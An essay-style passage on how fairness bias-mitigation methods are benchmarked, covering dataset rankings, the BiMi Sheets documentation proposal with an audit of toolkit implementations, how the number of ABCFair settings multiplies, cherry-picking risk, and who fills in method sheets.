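Sarridis and colleagues write that GroupDRO, EnD and Bias Balance do poorly on UrbanCars because their designers had a single attribute in mind. This explanation fits Bias Balance better than the other two, because Bias Balance does well on both datasets with one cue, Waterbirds and CelebA, and loses about 20 percentage points on UrbanCars. EnD's results on Waterbirds also seem to support it, since EnD is the best of the five methods there and second to last on UrbanCars, but both EnD and GroupDRO do poorly on CelebA too. Across all 12 methods, the number of cues doesn't explain most of the changes in rank, since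 the rank correlation is 0.85 between CelebA and UrbanCars and only 0.22 between CelebA and Waterbirds.

Testing the methods on UrbanCars alone, first with one cue and then with both, would separate the effect of the number of cues from other differences between datasets. The hyperparameters also need tuning for each method, because Sarridis and colleagues mostly used the values recommended in the original papers. GroupDRO trains specifically to improve results for the worst-performing group, so its low scores on all three datasets may be due to poor hyperparameters.

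### A standard information sheet for each method

Benchmark designers need to know which group formats a method accepts before they can vary the format. Defrance, Bied and colleagues proposed a standard information sheet for bias mitigation methods in *BiMi Sheets* (May 2025), after outlining the idea in a short paper, *BiMi sheets for bias mitigation methods* (2024).

A sheet documents the choices behind a method in six sections, which cover, among other things, the method's definition of fairness, where and how it intervenes, and the composition of sensitive attributes it supports. For exponentiated gradient, a sheet would record that the method works during training, can equalise selection rates or true positive rates, and accepts categorical groups but not parallel attributes. A user with three outcomes could check whether a method supports them before working with its code. Defrance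 and colleagues published 24 initial sheets and built an online platform for finding and creating them.

They also examined how well 20 implementations in existing toolkits are documented. A question mark in their table means the supported composition of sensitive attributes is unclear.

| Toolkit | Implementations | Supported attribute format unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | 13 | 11 |
| Fairlearn | 4 | 2 |
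| Others | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 13 |

For 65% of the implementations, this audit doesn't show whether a method accepts six racial groups, so users have to read the code or try it out. A method with a question mark may still handle more than two groups. The reweighing formula, for example, works for any number of groups, whatever a toolkit's documentation says. Missing documentation can thus lead researchers to reduce their data to two groups unnecessarily, or to leave out a baseline that would have run.

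An entry for the supported format would be most useful if it listed separately what the mathematics allows, what the code accepts and what experiments have tested, because these often differ. Boubekraoui and colleagues, for instance, define their extension of the exponentiated gradient method for any number of groups but compare only two in their experiments, so a plain "yes" under categorical groups would omit the limit of what was tested.

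### How many settings are too many?

ABCFair can produce 98 tables, one for each combination of seven sets of labels, seven fairness notions and two output types. With three group formats, there are 294 trade-off plots. A benchmark that added three versions of multiclass equalized odds and six summary measures would have thousands of plots, more than any researcher can discuss or any reader will study.

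Computing time grows more slowly than the number of plots, because one set of predictions is enough to measure every notion in every format, and new training is necessary only when the method has to target something else. Across the formats that each method supports, there are 10 binary, 9 categorical and 2 parallel versions, or 21 in total. With five strengths and five seeds, this is 525 runs per dataset for one fairness notion. All the ABCFair experiments took about 800 hours per processor. NH-Fair took more than 10,000 hours on graphics processors, mostly with two groups and two outcomes. Image models take much more computation to train than tabular ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that varying the setting is feasible. Thorough tuning for every format would take far more computing time.

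A more serious problem is that testing many settings makes it easier to find one that favors a particular method. If ten methods were equally good, each would come first in about 29 of the 294 plots by chance. The results aren't independent, so a lucky method could lead in many more. A researcher could then publish only the results from those settings and describe the settings as the relevant ones. Defrance and colleagues reduce this risk by making all their results public. Researchers who use the benchmark to promote their own method could also announce the setting before running the tests.

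### Comparisons without an overall winner

In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance and colleagues argue that bias depends on the domain, the task and the model, so no general leaderboard can exist, although some researchers want one to identify the baseline to beat. They warn of a "portability trap", in which people take a solution that suits one context and apply it in another where it is inappropriate.

Their argument is strong for the choice between scores and decisions. Averaging Fairret KL's results on scores with its results on decisions would not reflect any real user's needs, because a bank that applies a fixed threshold does not benefit from fair mean scores. The argument is weaker for the number of groups. A method that handles intersections well also satisfies users who care about each attribute separately, so a ranking for the intersectional format is somewhat useful for other formats too.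 The binary column in the ABCFair table is much less useful in this way, because methods that differ greatly in the other formats get similar results in it.

With separate leaderboards for a few common settings, researchers would still see which baseline to beat and where there are no results. ABCFair already provides such a ranking for yes-or-no decisions with parallel attributes, but it has none for tasks with three outcomes. NH-Fair has one dataset with seven outcomes and two groups.

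### Who fills in the sheets

Documentation takes effort, and the people who write it gain little from it. The 24 initial sheets are few compared with the 341 papers on mitigation methods that Hort and colleagues had found by July 2022. Developers also have a reason to be vague, because stating that a method handles only two groups makes it less attractive. Defrance and colleagues themselves name adoption as a challenge.

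Other people could fill in the sheets, but the 13 question marks in the audit suggest that outsiders often can't determine the supported format from the documentation. A conference could ask for the information when researchers submit a paper. The ABCFair paper, which Defrance and colleagues published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, already includes a checklist that covers items such as data splits, error bars and computing time. Adding the group format, the number of outcomes and the output type would take a few more lines. Researchers might still answer incorrectly, but reviewers could compare their answers with the experiments.

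Later benchmarks have adopted little of this. VB-Mitigator appeared two months after *BiMi Sheets* and cites neither it nor ABCFair. Tan and colleagues discuss ABCFair but use only two groups in their main tests. They say they did not use all the attributes in their datasets because of the computation required.
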